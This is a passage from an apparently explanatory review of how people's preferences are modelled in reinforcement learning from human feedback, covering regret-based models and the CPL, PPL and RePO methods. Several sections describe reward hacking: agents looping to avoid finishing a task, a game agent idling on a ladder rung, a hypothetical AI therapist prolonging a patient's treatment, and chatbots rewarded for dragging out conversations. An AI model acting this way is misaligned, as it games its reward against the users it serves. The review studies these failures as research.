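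Some of the effect of training may come from understanding the game better. Only 1 of 11 people trained in regret failed the comprehension and attention checks, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that if a group had merely learned the rewards better, its choices should have been the most predictable under both models, but no group's choices were. Still, people trained in regret were also somewhat more predictable under partial return than the control group was. Another weakness is that the significance tests treat each choice as a separate observation, even though each person made about 50.

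The new game replaced the van with a spaceship and changed the rewards. A move now earned −5, or −15 in an asteroid field, and the worst ending earned −100. Only the training in partial return carried over to this game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains why the regret training did not. Compared with people trained in partial return, those trained in regret found it harder to concentrate (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and rated themselves worse at working out the quantity (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7), even though they agreed more with the rule they were taught. There was also less room to improve, since regret already predicted 72.9 per cent of the control group's choices. The reward functions learned after regret training were still better than the control group's, although the choices had not moved towards regret. The researchers judged this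 from performance curves, without a significance test.

### Decisions or outcomes?

Only one of these experiments used a game in which regret and change in expected return differ. In it, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added their random tunnels to the delivery game. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, but either decision can turn out well or badly. One group of 10 people saw the question about better decision-making. Another saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to where the van ends up. A third saw the neutral question.

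Neither new question shifted choices significantly towards its intended model (p = 0.41 for regret and p = 0.88 for change in expected return). The question about which path to start with had a significant effect, but it moved people towards regret. The wording may have failed because a person choosing a path "to start with" may well think about which decision is wiser. In reward learning, however, the same question improved reward functions learned with change in expected return, while the question about decision-making had mixed results for regret. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that a simple change of wording can make people judge outcomes instead of decisions, or the reverse.

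### What people expect of the agent

Regret compares each action with the best possible behaviour, but a person watching a clumsy robot may not expect the best possible behaviour to follow. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people judge actions by what they think the agent will be able to do after training. Their belief-based model replaces the optimal advantage with $A^b(s, a) = Q^b(s, a) - V^b(s)$, where $b$ is the policy that the person expects the agent to follow:

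$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t A^b(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t A^b(s_t, a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how decisive the choices are. If the person expects perfect behaviour, this is the regret model. Otherwise $A^b$ can be positive, since an action may be better than what the person expects of the agent.

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. To add some numbers, suppose the cliff road has a reward of −2, the inland road −5, and falling off the cliff −100. Two people share these rewards and know the same map, but they differ in how well they expect the car to drive. With $\alpha = 1$, the person who expects perfect driving has a 95 per cent probability of preferring a clip that turns onto the cliff road to one that turns inland.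 The other person expects the car to fall one time in ten, so they value the turn onto the cliff road at −11.8 and almost always prefer the inland road.

To test whether such beliefs matter, the researchers recruited 259 people to compare clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of the car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious, for example overtaking a slow car or staying behind it. After attention checks and random removals to equalise the groups, 46 people remained in each.

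People who saw the crash gave more cautious answers than those who saw the safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we paired people at random from the two groups, the one who saw the crash would be the more cautious of the pair more often than the less cautious, by 31 percentage points. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others, so the study doesn't show what people assume when nobody has influenced them.

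In their strict forms, neither partial return nor regret allows for this effect, because the videos changed nothing about the clips, the rewards or the best possible driving. Bootstrapped return could explain at least part of it, because it includes the person's forecast, which the videos may have changed. But the study doesn't measure how well any of these models fits the choices, and other explanations are possible. For example, a crash video may make accidents more vivid, whether or not it changes opinions of this particular car. Dandekar and colleagues also asked the two video groups which skills the car should learn, and the language model GPT-4 rated the answers as less favourable after the crash video. This supports their explanation, though people who had just watched a car crash would probably write such answers even if the explanation were wrong. The analysis also used only the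 answers in which people reported extremely high confidence.

If beliefs do affect preferences, it matters what annotators believe. Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should judge by the best policy the agent can actually reach through training. This is the optimal policy if the agent can represent it and learns from unlimited, noiseless preferences, in which case the standard regret model is right. For noiseless comparisons of single steps, they prove that misjudging the value of one action by $\delta$ lowers the trained agent's expected return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $10\delta$ at a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9.

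They also simulated the consequences on a grid with cliffs, where the agent sometimes moved at random and the artificial annotator could be wrong about how often. When half the moves were random, the annotator's labels led to an average return of −8.45 if it assumed the agent never moved at random, and −7.36 if it assumed the true rate. With 30 per cent random moves, the returns were −4.07 and −3.70. With 10 per cent, however, assuming no random moves led to the higher return, 3.11 against 1.47.

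Assuming optimal behaviour was sometimes wrong in this grid, but underestimating a perfect agent reduced performance more. A perfect agent achieved 7.92 when the labels were based on perfect behaviour, but at most 3.49 when they were based on behaviour with any random moves.

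## What does RLHF learn if preferences follow regret?

Regret predicted people's choices in the delivery game better than partial return did, yet the developers of ChatGPT and many other successful RLHF systems relied on partial return. To explain this, Knox and colleagues asked in their 2023 paper what an algorithm learns if it is based on partial return but people choose by regret. They found that it learns the optimal advantage function, and that mistakenly using this as a reward function often does little harm.

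### Why the wrong formula can work

Both preference models add up a number $g$ for each step of a segment and put the difference between the two sums into the logistic curve:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} g(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} g(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

The function $g$ is the reward under partial return and the optimal advantage $A^*$ under regret. An algorithm that assumes partial return fits $g$ to the choices and treats the result as a reward function. If the choices follow regret, the result is instead an estimate of $A^*$.

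The agent then trains to collect as much of this supposed reward as possible. If the estimate is exact, the best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less. In the earlier grid, a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −2. The agent can therefore collect at most 0 from any state, and only by acting optimally throughout, so the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward function. The discount factor makes no difference, because the best attainable future reward is always 0.

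Exact advantages also speed up training, because the agent finds out immediately whether a step was good instead of connecting it with a reward many steps later. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, in 100 simulated environments. It learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards, even when the advantages were estimates based on 100,000 simulated preferences. But this training is unnecessary if the advantages are known, since the agent could take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

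This helps explain why assuming partial return worked better than assuming regret when the 2022 simulations generated preferences with one model and learned from them with the other. The reverse mistake, treating rewards as advantages, can change the optimal policies.

### Errors can keep the agent from finishing

In practice the estimates contain errors. Because of the constant shift described earlier, preferences between equally long segments don't determine whether the best action scores 0, 1 or −1. The shift doesn't affect an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action, but it can affect one that adds up the scores as reward. In the grid, a step away from the goal and a step back have a total advantage of −2. If every estimate is 1.5 too high, this loop earns +1, so the agent can collect reward forever by repeating it instead of reaching the goal. If the estimates are too low,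 an agent may end a task that it should continue.

Knox and colleagues predicted that the agent would avoid finishing if the most rewarding loop had a positive total, and would seek to finish if the total was negative. They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, segments of one or two steps, and choices with or without noise. In each run they compared an agent that used the estimates as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and the researchers correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

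So the mistake usually made no difference, at least in these small grids. But because Knox and colleagues don't know what determines whether the best loop comes out positive or negative, they warn designers against relying on partial return.

The fix described above for tasks that end early also reduces this problem. In 30 grids, it moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Subtracting the highest estimate in each state removes the bias completely, but Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the optimal policies if people do choose by partial return.

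### When means become ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* reaches the more worrying conclusion that the learned reward function can reward a state for its own sake when people value it only for what it leads to. This can happen when people choose by bootstrapped return with a correct forecast but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return.

The paper's example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state, from which each attempt to leave has a small chance of reaching a stepping stone. It can stay on the stepping stone, at a cost of 1 per step, or move on to the goal, which has a large reward. After the goal it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and an attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds one time in 100:

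| | Ordinary state | Stepping stone | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Optimal value, relative to the ordinary state | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

A complete cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. The stepping stone has almost the same value as the goal because it is only one step away. If the agent receives these values as rewards, staying on the stepping stone earns 18.6 per step, while the cycle earns about 0.4. The agent therefore stays there forever and loses 1 per step in true reward, the worst possible result.

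With these numbers, the agent behaves the same way even if its reward function is only 7 per cent value and 93 per cent true reward. The paper proves that, for any fixed share of value, however small, the agent will get stuck if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is small enough. It also proves that ordinary reward learning can produce a reward function that is entirely value. This happens when people compare single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states.

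An agent rewarded with exact advantages would not get stuck, because staying on the stepping stone has an advantage of about −1.2 and moving on has an advantage of 0. Unlike value, advantage rewards the agent only for good decisions, not for being in a good position.

Yet the two results don't require people to choose differently, because when both segments start in the same state, bootstrapped return with a correct forecast predicts the same choices as change in expected return. The important difference is what the algorithm can learn. In the means-and-ends result, the learned reward depends only on the state, so it can't penalise the decision to stay, whereas the function Knox and colleagues study also depends on the action.

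Even with such a function, fitting people's choices may not produce exact advantages. In the delivery game, people gave the start state's value only about half the weight that regret requires, so a reward function fitted to their choices could still include some state value.

Similarly, in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward function had to climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely, because the learned function rewarded being there and finishing would have ended the game. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist that keeps a patient practising short periods of abstaining from a compulsion, because a cured patient would need no more sessions. These cases illustrate the problem, but the theorem about small amounts of confusion covers only the three-state example.

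### Language models

When companies train chatbots with RLHF, annotators typically compare complete responses to the same conversation. In the terms used here, the conversation so far is the state and a response is one action. Each segment therefore has one step, and the algorithm learns a score for that step.

This training usually ignores later turns, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because an agent should normally maximize the total reward over the whole conversation. If the scores are optimal advantages, they already include each response's effect on later turns, so choosing the response with the highest score is right for any discount factor. The algorithm is the same under both interpretations, but the regret interpretation doesn't require assuming that later turns are unimportant.

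Suppose a user makes a vague request. The chatbot can guess what the user means, which has a reward of 5 and ends the conversation, or ask a clarifying question, which has a reward of -1 but leads to an answer with a reward of 10.

| | Guess | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 5 | −1 |
| Total reward | 5 | 9 |
| Optimal advantage | −4 | 0 |

The chatbot learns to guess if annotators choose by immediate reward, but learns to ask if they choose by regret. Ignoring later turns in training is therefore harmless only if annotators consider those turns when they choose. The success of chatbots trained this way doesn't show that annotators do so, and the human experiments on regret used driving games instead of conversations.

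The interpretations would lead to different algorithms if developers trained chatbots over several turns. If annotators choose by immediate reward, adding up the scores over the conversation gives the right answer, since −1 + 10 is more than 5. If they choose by regret, the sum is reliable only if the scores are exact advantages. Comparisons between responses to the same conversation can't guarantee this, because adding a number to every score for that conversation leaves all the preferences unchanged. These shifts don't affect the choice of a single response, but over several turns they could reward the chatbot for prolonging conversations or steering them towards topics with inflated scores.

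Knox and colleagues suggest using the regret model to learn a true reward function for multi-turn training, but they acknowledge that repeatedly computing optimal advantages would be difficult in such complex tasks.

### Learning without a reward function

If choices reveal which actions are best, an algorithm could learn a policy from them directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, developed a method of this kind, known as CPL. Knox is one of the co-authors. They use a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, with a weight of $\alpha$. In this setting, the optimal advantage equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the optimal policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Putting this into the regret model gives a formula that contains only the policy:

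$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

The algorithm adjusts the policy $\pi$ until it makes the observed choices as likely as possible. For example, with one-step segments and $\alpha = 1$, a policy that takes the preferred action 50 per cent of the time and the rejected one 10 per cent of the time gives the observed choice a probability of 83 per cent. The policy's action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so errors can't raise all the scores by the same amount.

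Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited preferences based on regret. With limited data, many policies fit the preferences equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has compared. The researchers therefore give rejected segments less weight, which keeps the policy closer to the behaviour in the data.

CPL was tested on six simulated robot tasks, with labels generated from estimated regret. The main comparison was with P-IQL, which assumes partial return to learn a reward function, then trains a policy on it. When the policy received the robot's state as numbers, CPL did better on five of the six tasks. When it received images, the results depended on the number of comparisons per segment. With many, CPL did better on four tasks and tied on one; with few, the methods were about equal. Training from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5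 with P-IQL.

With human preferences, CPL beat P-IQL on three of four data sets of simulated walking and hopping, but on the fourth it scored 48 to P-IQL's 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled that data set followed rules planned in advance instead of judging by regret.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains language models on preferences without a separate reward model. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which segments have one step and start in the same state.

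Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that CPL ignores which policy produced a segment. They define the regret of an action as $V^*(s) - Q^\pi(s, a)$, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the behaviour. Suppose a driver takes the correct turn but will probably miss the next one. The first turn has no regret under Knox and colleagues' definition, but it has some under Cho and colleagues' because their definition counts the driver's likely later mistakes. Cho and colleagues argue that without information about the policy, an algorithm can mistake bad decisions for bad luck. Their method, PPL, therefore records which policy produced each segment.

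Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the same six robot tasks, with four data sets for each. PPL had a higher success rate than CPL in 22 of the 24 comparisons and than P-IQL in 14. Surprisingly, P-IQL had a higher success rate than CPL in 23, almost the reverse of the earlier result. Cho and colleagues say their labels may have been noisier than those in the CPL study. The labels came from estimated regret, so P-IQL's success also fits the finding that assuming partial return can work well when preferences follow regret.

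Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapted PPL to language models as RePO. They assume that people judge an unfinished answer by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with better alternatives. They criticise reward-based methods for treating these judgements as immediate rewards, and DPO for implicitly assuming that the model in training wrote the responses. RePO corrects for how the model that wrote the responses would probably have continued them.

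Kim and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on about 16,000 pairs of responses. With the larger model, RePO won 55 per cent of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark after adjustment for length, while DPO won 33 per cent. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, RePO scored 60.1 and DPO 44.5, but KTO, a method based on how people weigh gains and losses rather than on regret, scored 63.9.

RePO also beat DPO on most of the mathematics tests, but Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO. They also added pairs in which a correct solution was preferred to the same solution with its ending removed. With these pairs, the smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 72.6 to 77.7 per cent under DPO and stayed at about 80 per cent under RePO. They conclude that RePO already favours complete solutions. However, the labels came from an AI judge or from checking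 answers, so these results don't show that people choose by regret.

*SP3O* does not assume that people know the optimal policy. Its model scores a segment by adding the rewards before the last step to an estimate of the reward the agent will collect from then on if it continues as before. The estimate may contain errors, which discounting reduces more in longer segments. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error keeps 96 per cent of its size in a five-step segment and 61 per cent in a 50-step one. But longer segments allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time, so the best length is a compromise.

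The algorithm collects repeated preferences for each pair of segments, infers the difference in score from how often each segment wins, and uses that difference to improve the policy. On the longest tasks in three simulated robot environments, it outperformed three other methods that don't use reward models, for at least one of the segment lengths tested. In an experiment on making a language model less toxic, it beat a version of DPO but did about as well as P3O, the method it generalises. The preferences were again simulated, and the robot experiments used 50 answers per pair, which would be expensive to collect from people.
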